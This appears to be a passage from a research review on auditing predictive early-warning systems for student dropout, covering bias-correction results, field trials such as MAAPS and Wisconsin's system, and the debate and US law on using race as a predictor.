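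As McConvey and colleagues implemented them, two corrections, reject option and bias mitigation, treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. For residency, that group was international students, whom the model already predicted to succeed more often, so both corrections favored the wrong group. Bias mitigation removed the flags from 706 international students and raised the group's miss rate from 56% to 77%. The published rates imply that about four in five of those 706 students did not complete on time.

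The correction was misdirected whether being flagged helps or harms a student. International students who struggled were already more likely to miss out on help, and those who succeeded were already less likely to be flagged by mistake. Bias mitigation gave the same residency result with each of 20 random starting points because the error was in the rule that chose the group.

McConvey and colleagues then changed that rule to favour domestic students, the group that the model flagged more often. Bias mitigation now changed nothing, but reject option worked much better. The gap in false alarm rates shrank from 6.0 percentage points to 0.9, and the gap in miss rates from 12.5 to 3.7. McConvey and colleagues stress the harm to domestic students, whose miss rate rose from 44% to 50%. By the published rates, the model missed about 510 more struggling domestic students and about 280 fewer struggling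 international ones, while flagging roughly 300 fewer students overall. Despite that harm, this is the study's clearest case of a correction narrowing both gaps without exceeding advisers' capacity, and it qualifies the paper's conclusion that no method delivered consistent gains.

The most damaging result came from applying modification with bias scores to gender, which raised the miss rate from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. False alarms almost disappeared because the method removed most flags, leaving 4% of women and 9% of men flagged. The published rates imply that the method missed about 3,400 more students who would not complete on time and raised about 1,500 fewer false alarms.

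The method allowed a gap of up to five percentage points in false alarm rates. The gap between men, at 7%, and women, at 3%, was already within that limit. The 42 test students of unknown gender had a rate of 33%, so the method was probably reacting to a group that made up 0.1% of the data. McConvey and colleagues call such results "fairness theatre", meaning that a measure on the university's dashboard improves while the errors that students experience stay the same or get worse.

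Group-balanced conformal prediction sharply reduced misses, but only because it flagged about half of all students, and the advising staff could handle about 8% to 25%. In the paper's example, a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to give each adviser about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. However, the authors chose the target of half. The same method could flag 18% of each group, close to the overall share flagged before correction, but they did not report how that would have performed.

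Even the preliminary step of adjusting the probabilities affected fairness. McConvey and colleagues had trained the replica with extra synthetic examples of unsuccessful students, which probably made it overestimate risk. The adjustment reduced the number of flags and raised miss rates. The gap between domestic and international students' miss rates grew from 4 to 12.5 points, more than the "slight" widening McConvey and colleagues describe. A vendor that reports only its model's overall calibration would not reveal such a change.

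They also had to abandon a seventh correction, xOrder, because its published form handles only two groups at a time and comparing domestic with international students would have taken months of computing. A university that wants to correct scores will probably find that some recommended methods do not work on its data.

### An audit that needs only scores, outcomes and group labels

A university can audit a purchased system without seeing how it works internally. The university needs the score advisers used for each student, the student's eventual outcome, and a separate record of the student's demographic group. It should save the scores when advisers use them, because the vendor may later update them.

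1. **Choose the decision.** The auditor writes down what a flag leads to, such as a call, a tutoring place or advice to change major. If staff use the score for several purposes, each needs its own audit, because a different error may matter in each.

2. **Fix the capacity.** If advisers can see 600 of 4,000 new students, the audit should use the cut-off that flags the riskiest 15%. Error rates at a cut-off that nobody uses describe a list that nobody receives. Any proposed correction should also flag about 600 students, since an increase in flags can make miss rates look better without improving the predictions.

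3. **Count the errors.** For each group, the auditor fills in the two-by-two table of flags and outcomes and calculates the false alarm rate, miss rate and precision. The number of students behind each rate should appear beside it.

4. **Check calibration near the cut-off.** The auditor compares how often students from each group left when their scores fell in a narrow band around the cut-off. If 45% of group B's students in that band left and only 35% of group A's, giving more of the next appointments to group B would reach more leavers. A narrow band avoids the weakness of the swap method used in Virginia, which averages over everyone selected. If the vendor supplies only labels such as low, moderate and high risk, the auditor can compare leaving rates within each label, though this is less precise.

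5. **Add confidence intervals.** A gap between two groups needs its own interval, which shows how large or small the true gap could plausibly be.

6. **Check combined groups.** Suppose that the model misses 60% of struggling international women and domestic men, but only 30% of struggling domestic women and international men. If the four groups have equal numbers of leavers, the miss rate is 45% for women, men, domestic students and international students alike. Audits of gender and residency would each find perfect equality. All six of the Ontario corrections adjusted one attribute at a time and could not have addressed such a pattern.

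7. **Repeat the audit each year.** International enrolment at Ontario's colleges grew sixfold between 2009 and 2019, and a federal cap on visas followed in 2024. A model that learned from one of these periods may make different errors in another. Vendors also retrain their models, and EAB warns that the high-impact predictors can change from one version to the next even when the data are similar.

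This audit can show whether a model's errors are unequal, but not whether removing race would change them, because the university has only one set of scores. If the vendor also scores last year's students with a model trained without race, the auditor can repeat steps 3 to 6 and compare the results. A contract can require the vendor to provide this second set of scores before the university decides which version to use. McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that provide for regular audits and for retraining when a college's circumstances change. They caution that these provisions are often ineffective when the college lacks technical expertise or the vendor does not cooperate.

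### When a group has 42 students

The Ontario test set had only 42 students of unknown gender, so the model's error rates for them are uncertain. The model wrongly flagged 6 of the 18 who succeeded, a false alarm rate of 33% (95% confidence interval 12% to 57%). It missed 7 of the 24 who did not succeed, or 29% (12% to 48%).

 

Even the low end of the interval for the false alarm rate is above the rates for men (7%) and women (3%), so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But the audit can't show whether the true rate is nearly twice the rate for men or eight times that rate.

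An apparent improvement in such a group can depend on one student. Two of the corrections, GetFair and reject option, lowered the group's false alarm rate from 33% to 28% by flagging one fewer successful student. Both also missed three more students who did not succeed.

The width of an interval also depends on how it is calculated. After modification with bias scores, none of the 18 successful students had a flag, and the published interval for the false alarm rate runs from 0% to 0%. McConvey and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling the same students, which can never produce a false alarm if none of the 18 had one. A standard exact calculation would allow a true rate of up to about 19%.

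A university can combine several years of data to get a larger sample, but the Ontario college recorded only 154 such students among 168,550. Pooling would also mix students who identify as non-binary with those whose records are incomplete. For groups this small, staff can review individual cases and ask students about their experience, which would reveal more than calculating the statistics more precisely. Publishing the counts may identify people, a risk that Massachusetts Amherst's rule on figures of 20 or below addresses, so some of this work has to stay inside the university.

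### When help changes the outcomes

An early-warning system is harder to audit because it is supposed to prevent the outcomes it predicts. For example, a model might flag 100 students in each of two groups, 50 of whom in each group would leave without help. If advisers persuade 20 of the 50 in group A to stay, but only 5 of the 50 in group B, the records will show that 30 flagged students left in group A and 45 in group B.

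An auditor who did not know about the help would conclude that flags on group A were less reliable, at 30% precision compared with 45%. The natural correction would be to flag fewer students in group A, even though that group benefited most from being flagged. If the vendor retrained the model on the same records, the new model would rate students like those in group A as lower risk and might flag fewer of them the next year.

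McConvey and colleagues had no record of who received help, so some of the false alarms in the Ontario audit may be students who finished because advisers helped them. The same may be true of some of the wrong predictions in Wisconsin.

To limit the problem, a university should record whom advisers contacted, when, and what help each student accepted. It can then check whether contact was more common or more successful in one group, although students who accept help may differ from those who refuse it. With a new system, the university can run a cleaner test by calculating scores for one term without showing them to anyone, continuing its usual support, and comparing the scores with the outcomes. The usual support would still affect those outcomes, but the new flags would not.

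## Field trials and evaluations: whether unequal flags lead to unequal outcomes

Unequal error rates affect students only through what staff do after a flag and whether it helps. In the Ontario audit, the model failed to flag 44% of the domestic students who did not complete on time and 56% of the international students who did not. Suppose advisers contact every flagged student, and this helps one in ten of those who would otherwise miss on-time completion to achieve it. Out of every 1,000 students in each group who would otherwise not complete on time, flagged or not, the contact would help 56 domestic students and 44 international students, so a 12-point gap in miss rates would become a 1.2-point gap in outcomes. If the contact had no effect, the flags would create no gap. If it discouraged students, domestic students would be worse off because the model flags more of them.

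To find out which of these happens, researchers have to compare similar students, only some of whom got the flag or the help. Random assignment is the most reliable way to make the groups similar.

### The eleven-university trial

The largest trial of this kind, Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), began in autumn 2016 at 11 large public universities. Before Georgia State University launched it, the university's vice provost Tim Renick said in Academic Impressions' *How Georgia State University Plans to Use Predictive Analytics* that many institutions used predictive data but nobody had done a validated study of its effects. Ithaka S+R's independent evaluation, *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, follows the students for six years.

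All the students had low incomes or were the first in their families to attend college. Half received their university's usual advising, and the other half also got a dedicated adviser. These advisers typically started with no more than 150 students each. They reviewed students' degree plans regularly and contacted students when an alert suggested a problem. Ten universities ended the programme after three years. Georgia State continued it for six, according to most of the evaluation, although the passage on adviser records gives spring 2020 as the end date there.

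Ithaka S+R analysed 10,037 students, counting degrees earned at any institution.

| | Usual advising | MAAPS advising | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites: graduated | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| All sites: graduated or still enrolled | 77% | 76% | −1 |
| Georgia State: graduated | 61% | 68% | +7 |
| Georgia State, Black students: graduated | 55% | 70% | +15 |
| Georgia State, other students: graduated | 68% | 69% | +1 |
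| UC Riverside: graduated or still enrolled | 85% | 80% | −5 |

Neither overall difference is statistically significant, and the sample is large enough to rule out an average gain in the graduation rate of more than about two percentage points. Arnold Ventures' *Long-Term Follow-Up of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, a summary by one of the trial's funders, reports no effect after four years either. Nine of the 11 universities had no significant result on either outcome.

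The results for single universities call for caution. Ithaka S+R counted a result as significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time. With two outcomes at 11 sites, there were 22 tests, so chance alone would produce about two significant results, which is how many there were. The Riverside result depends on the 38 students in one group and 20 in the other who had not graduated but were still enrolled in the last term.

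Georgia State's gain is more credible. The university had developed the approach, and its MAAPS students were already 0.16 grade points and six credits ahead after four years. Still, with 964 students, the seven-point gain has a margin of error of about six points.

Many of the other universities never delivered the full programme. Eight kept each student's departmental adviser and added a second one, which confused students and annoyed some of the original advisers. A few had no working alert system for the first half of the trial. Six sites lost advisers or other staff within two years, which pushed caseloads well above 150. The average result is therefore weak evidence of what the programme could achieve in ideal conditions, but it is a fair guide to what a university might get by buying alerts and hiring a few advisers.

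### What the prediction adds to the advising

The trial tested predictions, degree plans and extra advisers together. Intensive advising may work without any algorithm. Ithaka S+R's first-year report, *Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS)*, cites earlier coaching programmes that raised retention by 9 to 14 percent. At Georgia State, students with the usual advising also received data-based outreach, but less intensively. The seven-point gain there therefore shows the effect of adding more advising to an existing alert system, not the effect of the alerts themselves.

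A Dutch experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the prediction. At a large university that already had student counsellors, researchers randomly varied whether counselling used each student's predicted risk. *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (2021) reports that the system identified at-risk students accurately, but that giving counsellors this information neither reduced first-year dropout nor improved grades. The paper suggests that counsellors may also need advice on what to do. At that university, more accurate or more equal flags would have made little difference unless the counselling had changed too.

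*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied what Georgia State's MAAPS advisers contributed. Five advisers had logged 5,269 meetings, choosing from 20 kinds of intervention, such as correcting a schedule or sending the student to an instructor. One adviser learned that a student's medical condition ruled out long walks and found classes in nearby buildings, using information that a model trained on administrative records would not have had.

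Schechtman and colleagues tested whether students who received a given intervention later had different outcomes from students with similar records who did not. If so, either the intervention changed the outcome or the adviser knew something the records did not contain. Five kinds of intervention passed this test, and from these the researchers estimate that advisers plausibly used such knowledge to target about two in three interventions. The test cannot prove that they did. Advisers may also give more help to students who are already in trouble, which can make useful advice look harmful. The advisers' notes support the researchers' interpretation, since they often mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances. But the old risk scores were unavailable, so the researchers could not check how often advisers followed or ignored them.

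### Does predictive advising narrow racial gaps?

Georgia State is the usual example of predictive advising closing racial gaps. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (Dutta, 2026) describes the university's own account, in which six-year graduation rates rose after the alert system started in 2012 and the gaps by race and income narrowed sharply, in some reports almost to zero.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the predictions caused this, because Georgia State also hired enough advisers to reach students within about 48 hours of an alert and began giving small grants to students who were on track academically but owed the university money. Dutta concludes that the model is "the smallest part of the system", which is plausible, though no trial has measured each part separately.

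Purdue's Course Signals shows another way that simple comparisons mislead. Purdue reported better retention among students who had taken courses with the traffic-light warnings. Critics replied that students took more of these courses because they had stayed longer, since someone who leaves after one term has little chance to take a second. The retention figures would therefore have looked good even if the warnings had done nothing.

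The MAAPS trial offers better evidence on Georgia State. Among students with usual advising, who were already covered by the university's alert system, 55% of Black students and 68% of others graduated. Among students with MAAPS advising, the gap disappeared. The 13-point gap under usual advising is hard to reconcile with near parity, although it has a margin of error of about nine points and the trial covered only low-income and first-generation students.

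The programme's effect on Black students differed from its effect on others by 14 points after adjustment, which was statistically significant. But Ithaka S+R followed up Black students at Georgia State because earlier exploratory results there had looked promising, and across all 11 universities the programme had no significant effect on Black students' graduation. Another university would need to test the programme before expecting the same result.

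Georgia State's alert models do not use race, but Black students in the MAAPS group had more contacts that they did not initiate, averaging 22.5 over four years compared with 20.4 for other students. They also received more interventions, averaging 47.0 compared with 42.2. An audit of flag rates would have recorded this as a disparity, although Black students were the group that gained.

Ithaka S+R suggests that the extra contact may partly explain the gain, but it can explain only a little. If every intervention were equally useful, 11% more interventions would produce an effect about 11% larger, whereas the measured effects were 15 points and 1 point. Either the help suited Black students' circumstances better or chance exaggerated the difference.

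The trial also provides evidence against the fear that risk scores steer Black students out of science. In spring 2020, 16% of Black students and 16% of other students in Georgia State's sample were majoring in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the shares were also equal within the MAAPS group. This evidence comes from one university, where human advisers interpreted the scores and students could not see them.

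### Wisconsin's schools

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which comes from secondary education, is the largest deployed system with a published evaluation of its effects. It scored pupils before they entered high school, using more than 40 predictors, including race, gender and family income. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) analysed almost a decade of its records, covering more than 200,000 pupils.

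The AUC was 0.80. On-time graduation rates were nearly 97% for pupils labelled low risk, 83% for moderate and just under 70% for high. The last figure explains The Markup's finding that predictions of failure were usually wrong. The state labelled pupils high risk if their estimated chance of graduating was below roughly 76%, so most of them were likely to graduate. The label can help allocate tutoring, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a forecast that a particular pupil will drop out.

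The Markup also reported more false alarms among Black and Hispanic pupils. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores gave White pupils priority over equally at-risk pupils of other races. Where 80% of pupils graduated, White pupils had an average score of about 35 out of 100, while other pupils averaged close to 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore reach the White pupils first. As in Virginia, a group can have more false alarms and still be too low on the list for help. Wisconsin's model used each pupil's race, so including race does not guarantee that scores mean the same thing for every group.

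The researchers used a method called regression discontinuity to estimate whether the labels affected whether pupils graduated. They compared pupils just above and just below a cut-off. A pupil scoring 75.4 was labelled high-risk and one scoring 75.6 was labelled moderate, although the two were practically alike.

| Change of label | Effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cut-off |
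|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

The labels may have helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect. Results were similar for non-White pupils and for those eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, as far as such small samples can show. The estimates apply only to pupils near the cut-offs, not to those with the lowest scores.

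Little is known about what schools did with the labels. The state recommended attending to high-risk pupils first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it did not prescribe how to act and did not systematically collect data on the help pupils then received. In two earlier randomised trials, whole schools received an early-warning system. One trial covered 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and low grade averages had not changed. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) adds that course failures also fell. The other trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar findings.

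#### Ranking schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending, average test scores and racial make-up. Each model identified the 11% of pupils it rated most at risk. Of these pupils, 61% graduated in the full model's group and 68% in the school-level model's group. They argue that if a programme raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it will produce as many extra graduates in either group.

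This conclusion holds only if the programme works equally well for everyone who is not already almost certain to graduate. If it helps only pupils who would otherwise fail, the full model is better, because it finds 39 of them in every hundred, compared with 32 for the school-level model. The school-level model also misses struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10% of pupils in the test data fell outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

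The school-level model contains no individual demographic variables, yet it identifies a similarly at-risk group because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated. Five schools, where over two-thirds of pupils are Black or Hispanic, account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Removing race from each pupil's record does little to hide race there, but ranking schools gives the state different options, such as paying for smaller classes. Perdomo called this approach "much more actionable" in an interview with The Markup (2023). The researchers warn against assuming that it would work in places with a different social geography, and a single university may have much less variation of this kind to use.

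In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores, telling districts that it wanted to explore tools that met current needs. On-time graduation reached 92% in 2024–25, the highest since the current measure began in 2009–10, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. This does not show that the system had been holding pupils back, because most of the class of 2025 were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when the system was still running, and many other things changed in those years.

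### What a risk label does by itself

A label could harm a student even when the help that comes with it is good. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students in Wisconsin give their account, and one writes that the words "high risk" target students of colour and do not motivate them to graduate. They add that many fellow students were surprised to learn the system existed. If students do not know their label, it can affect them only through the adults who do.

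The Wisconsin comparison comes closest to an experiment on this question. Pupils on either side of the high-risk cut-off differed in their label and in any help it triggered, so the estimate combines both effects. Its confidence interval makes a net loss of more than about two percentage points in the graduation rate unlikely for pupils near the cut-off, but a discouraging label could still have cancelled out part of the benefit of tutoring. Separating the two effects would require a trial in which some students receive the same help without being labelled.

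Research on how staff respond to scores comes mostly from other fields. Schechtman and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Green and Chen in which people followed algorithmic risk scores selectively, often in ways that amplified existing bias. They also cite work by Gillis and others showing that an algorithm can increase or reduce a decision-maker's bias toward a group depending on whether it uses group membership as a predictor. Deleting race might therefore change how advisers treat students even if it barely changes the scores. For example, an adviser who knows that the model ignores race might privately adjust for it, in either direction. Corrected scores can also fail if staff ignore them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that staff may do this when they disagree with the correction.

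### Who will leave and who will benefit

Early-warning systems rank students by how likely they are to leave, but a university with few appointments to offer needs to know how much an appointment would change each student's chance of staying. Ranking students by that effect can produce a very different order, because some high-risk students have already decided to leave, while some at moderate risk need only a reminder.

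Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, measured the effect of email and text reminders to renew applications for federal financial aid. The trials included over 53,000 students at the City University of New York's community colleges in 2017 and 2018. The reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

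The researchers used the 2017 data to simulate sending reminders to only half of the students. Choosing at random would achieve half of the total gain. Choosing the students least likely to apply, as an early-warning system does, achieved less than half. The best rule achieved about 75% of the gain by starting with students whose chances of applying were intermediate and leaving those with the lowest chances until last. Students who had dropped out during the year responded less to the reminders, which helps explain why targeting the students least likely to apply did worse.

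A simple model reproduces the pattern. Suppose a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor, 1.5. A 10% chance of applying then rises to 14%, a 50% chance to 60%, and a 90% chance to 93%, so the student who started at 50% gains the most.

The trial shows that a university cannot assume the students at greatest risk will benefit most. However, filling in a form is much easier than passing a course, and tutoring might still help the weakest students most.

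Deleting a demographic variable can therefore have opposite effects on outcomes in two universities with identical predictions. In case 2 of the invented examples, all 500 appointments went to group B under the aware model, while about 143 went to group A under the blind model. Suppose an appointment lowers the chance of leaving by 15 points in one group and 5 in the other. Without appointments, the groups' leaving rates would differ by 22 points.

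| | Students kept, aware / blind | Gap in leaving rates, aware / blind |
|---|---|---|
| Help works better for group B | 75 / 61 | 14.5 / 17.4 points |
| Help works better for group A | 25 / 39 | 19.5 / 22.4 points |

Deleting the variable leaves the university with 14 fewer students if help works better for group B, and 14 more if it works better for group A. In both cases, the gap is wider than under the aware model. The false alarm and miss rates are the same in both rows, so the university could not determine from an audit of the predictions which row describes its students.

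None of these trials randomly assigned students to an attribute-blind or an attribute-aware model, so there is no direct field evidence on how deleting the attributes affects retention. Simulation cannot supply that evidence. da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026), in *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, modelled a rule for supporting Open University students after a week without online activity. The gaps in predicted persistence by gender and disability changed by only about 0.05 percentage points. But the data contained no record of any support, so the researchers assumed its effect, and they state that their results are not causal.

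A university with more flagged students than appointments could test whether unequal flags lead to unequal outcomes by offering appointments at random to students near the cut-off, recording who received help and comparing outcomes by group. It would need many students, since even Georgia State's estimate for Black students has a margin of error of about nine points. It would also need data on each student's demographic group, as it would for an audit.

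## Arguments and law on using demographic data as predictors or only for audits

A university has three options for handling protected attributes such as race and sex:

1. give protected attributes to the model as predictors
2. leave them out of the model but keep them for audits
3. neither collect them nor compare results between groups

A call to "take race out of the algorithm" could mean the second policy or the third. Both produce the same model, but only the second lets the university find the model's errors.

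Researchers and vendors differ on whether to use demographic data as predictors. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* cites a 2020 review of educational data-mining papers, in which about half of the papers that analysed demographic data used it for prediction. Among commercial systems for American schools, PowerSchool's risk model uses demographic predictors, while BrightBytes and Infinite Campus leave them out.

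### The case against demographic predictors

Ryan Baker, Lief Esbenshade and two colleagues argue in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* that demographic data should be used only for audits. They reason that advisers need to know why a student is at risk to choose the right help. Frequent absence or late work gives advisers something to act on, but race does not, because a university cannot change it and two students with similar disadvantages may need different help. One may be missing classes to care for a relative, while another attends but has lost interest.

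This is a good reason not to show advisers race as an explanation, but a weaker reason to keep it out of the ranking that decides whom to contact first. A university could use race in the ranking and show advisers only the factors they can influence, but advisers could not then tell students the full reason for the call.

Baker and colleagues also argue that a demographic variable can push more useful predictors out of a model. Suppose homelessness makes students miss school and also raises their risk of dropping out for other reasons. If the model includes homelessness as a variable, it may give less weight to attendance, which the school can do something about. They report that in some deployed systems, a single demographic variable accounted for over a quarter of the model's predictive power.

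Leaving homelessness out of a regression would exaggerate the importance of attendance, just as the blind model in case 2 of the invented examples exaggerated the importance of low grades. An adviser might then expect too much from improving attendance. The objection applies better to methods that drop a predictor once another one provides most of the same information.

Another objection to using race as a predictor is that it stays the same whatever the university does. If a support programme raises Black students' completion rate, a model that adds a fixed amount of risk for being Black will then overstate their risk. Baker and colleagues call this "a form of demographic destiny". Retraining the model each year would reduce the problem, but only after a delay, because a model that predicts six-year graduation is trained on students who enrolled at least six years earlier.

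#### Outcomes that already contain bias

The next premise is that the outcomes in the training data may reflect discrimination. Baker and colleagues describe a 2013 conference paper in which an unnamed demographic variable improved predictions of course grades. When asked after the talk, the researchers said the variable was race. Among students with identical assignment grades and participation, those from a historically disadvantaged group received lower final grades. Baker and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the instructors' bias, and that warning those instructors about these students might not help.

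This argument applies better to predicting grades than to predicting whether students leave. A biased grade is a poor measure of what a student learned, so a model that reproduces it gives a wrong estimate of learning. But when a student leaves because of unfair grades, the record of that departure is accurate. A model that leaves out race may miss some students who need help, even though it avoids repeating the instructors' judgment. Baker and colleagues would rather find such bias by comparing groups directly and address it by changing the grading or the programme. A university could do that and still want accurate predictions for the students already enrolled.

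They also worry that an adviser who sees race among the reasons for a flag may take poor results as natural for that group and then expect less of the student. This is plausible, but none of the field trials of early-warning systems compared advisers who were shown race as a reason with advisers who were not.

#### Crude categories

Demographic categories can also group people who have little in common. Baker and colleagues cite Seattle, where nearly 40% of students classed as Black or African American speak a language other than English at home. A model that relies on the category may predict well for its typical members and badly for the rest. Adding a demographic variable can also worsen predictions for very small groups. For example, Black and Native American students might both receive harsh discipline for minor offences, but the data might include too few Native Americans for the model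 to learn anything from that category. Adding a variable for Black students could then make the model drop disciplinary records, which had also helped it predict for Native Americans.

The objection has merit, but a blind model groups people even more broadly, because it applies one set of weights to everyone. The second policy has the same problem, since an audit that compares "Black" and "White" students can hide large differences within each category.

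Students from advantaged groups can lose out too. A model that relies heavily on demographics might rate a wealthy White man as low-risk even though he is failing his classes, so he would miss any help the university offers to flagged students.

### The charge of colour-blindness

The main argument for including protected attributes is that some models make systematic errors without them. In Virginia, adding race improved the calibration of the course model but had no useful effect on the degree model. Supporters therefore need evidence that demographic data helps the particular model they want to use.

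Yu and colleagues also argue for including demographic variables on grounds other than accuracy. They say that deliberately excluding them could be seen as subscribing to a "colorblind" ideology, which critics regard as racist because it preserves existing inequality.

Baker and colleagues answer this charge using the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's account of four ways people justify racial inequality without mentioning race directly. They may appeal to equal opportunity in the abstract, treat segregation as natural, blame a group's culture, or claim that racism no longer matters much. Leaving race out of a model could encourage the first and last. If a school suspends Black pupils more harshly for the same behaviour, a model that omits race will link suspension to dropping out, and staff may blame the pupils.

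If race is a predictor, an adviser who sees it listed as a risk factor may blame the student's culture and overlook what the university is doing wrong. Baker and colleagues add that a university that removes race from the predictors can still consider it by comparing outcomes and errors across racial groups.

That reply works for the second policy but not for the third, because a university that never looks at results by race cannot tell when its model, or its teaching, is failing one group. The charge of colour-blindness is therefore strongest against universities that stop collecting or examining the data. If a university audits its model and acts on the results, the remaining dispute is mostly about whether race improves the predictions.

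### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Much of the debate mixes claims about how models and advisers behave with claims about how a university ought to treat people.

| Premise | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Protected attributes improve predictions for some groups | Calibration and error rates with and without them, on the university's own records |
| They push out predictors that advisers could act on | The weights of the other predictors in both models |
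| Advisers who see race as a reason treat students worse | A trial in which only some advisers see it |
| The recorded outcome is distorted for one group | An independent measure of the true outcome, which universities rarely have |
| Race should not change a student's place in the queue | No data can settle this; it is a view about equal treatment |
| Students at the greatest risk should come first, even if finding them requires race | No data can settle this; it is a view about need |

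The last two premises conflict even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a Black student and a White student have the same record, a model that includes race correctly predicts a slightly lower chance of passing for the Black student, and the college has one tutoring place left. Someone who puts need first would give the place to the Black student. Someone who thinks race should never decide between two students with the same record would object, however accurate the model was.

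Someone who thinks help should go first to the students who need it most would have to accept less help for poorer students if a more accurate ranking moved them down the list. Someone who objects to judging students by group averages has to explain why a model should still be allowed to judge them by their high school or major. One possible answer is that race has a history of abuse that those categories lack.

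Baker and colleagues see less danger in using demographic predictors when the student makes the final choice, as when software suggests colleges to a first-generation applicant. They see more when the university decides, especially if it uses predicted success to select applicants. Most early-warning systems fall in between, because students can refuse help but the university decides who is offered it.

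### American limits on using race as a predictor

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" in programmes that receive federal money, which includes most universities. The Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution also binds public universities directly. In a rule published in December, the Department of Justice (2025) cites the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Bakke* for the principle that Title VI prohibits the same racial classifications as the Equal Protection Clause. Private universities that accept federal money therefore face the same limits on using race as public ones.

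Courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications, which means a university must have a compelling interest and narrowly tailor its use of race to that interest. They apply a somewhat easier test to classifications by sex, which requires an "exceedingly persuasive justification" and a substantial relation to an important objective. Title IX also prohibits sex discrimination in federally funded education. None of these laws protects income or first-generation status as such.

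A model that uses race can give different scores to two students who differ only in race. If the cut-off falls between those scores, only one gets a call. This looks like disparate treatment, but whether it is unlawful is unsettled.

In the Department of Justice's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), the US Attorney General wrote that using race or sex to allocate resources or places in a programme is unlawful except in rare cases. The examples include scholarships and mentoring reserved for one racial group, but not a statistical model in which race is one of hundreds of predictors. A university using such a model could argue that its tutoring is open to students of every race who have a high enough risk. The argument is weaker when places are scarce, because moving one student up the list moves another down.

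A university would also have to explain why it needs to use race. That is difficult because blind models were about as accurate as aware ones in some experiments, and a narrowly tailored policy should not use race if a race-neutral model works equally well. A college with results like those of Virginia's course model would have a better case, but it would still have to persuade a court that more accurate outreach is a compelling interest.

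#### How far does the 2023 admissions ruling reach?

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court largely ended affirmative action in college admissions. People disagree about what the ruling means for support after students enrol. Its equal-protection reasoning is general, but an applicant competing for a place is in a different position from a student whose adviser calls about a missed assignment.

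According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NAACP v. U.S. Department of Education*, the Department of Education warned in a letter of 14 February 2025 that racially discriminatory practices in diversity programmes, including in training and instruction, could violate federal law. In April it also sent letters seeking certification of compliance, but these went to the state agencies that oversee schools, not to universities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Education Department's DEI Certification Requirement for Schools* (2026).

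The NAACP, a civil rights organization, challenged the February letter, won a preliminary injunction in 2025 and announced a settlement in February 2026 (NAACP, 2026). By then, the administration had dropped its appeal in a related case. A settlement does not decide how far the admissions ruling extends, so universities still lack a clear answer about student support. They also have less official advice. In November 2026, The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026) reported that the departments had withdrawn guidance for colleges on race-conscious admissions.

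#### Proxies and intent

A university that deletes race from its model can still face a disparate-treatment claim. The Attorney General's guidance treats a neutral criterion, such as first-generation status or geography, as an unlawful proxy if an institution selects it because it correlates with race, or uses it intending to help or harm a racial group.

The same predictor could therefore be lawful at one university and unlawful at another. A university has a reason unrelated to race if it includes postcodes because they improve its predictions, but not if it adds them in the hope of getting the same list after lawyers tell it to delete race. The law is less clear if a university adds postcodes without that aim and keeps them after an audit shows they are a pure proxy for race. The guidance advises institutions to document legitimate reasons for any criterion that might correlate with a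 protected characteristic, so a retention team should record why it chose each predictor.

### Unequal effects no longer breach the federal rules

From the 1970s, the Department of Education's Title VI regulations also prohibited some policies with unequal effects, even if those effects were unintended. Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education Ends Disparate Impact Enforcement Under Title VI* (2026), a law firm's guide for universities, explains that if a neutral policy disproportionately affected one race, the university had to show that the policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed. An early-warning system that missed far more struggling students of one race could in principle have led to such an inquiry. A second model with similar accuracy and smaller gaps would have been relevant evidence of a less discriminatory alternative.

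In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court decided that private individuals could not sue under these regulations, so only the government could enforce them. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid.

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Justice removed this liability from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025. The Department of Education (2026) did the same in a rule that took effect on 24 July 2026, and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services did so on the same day.

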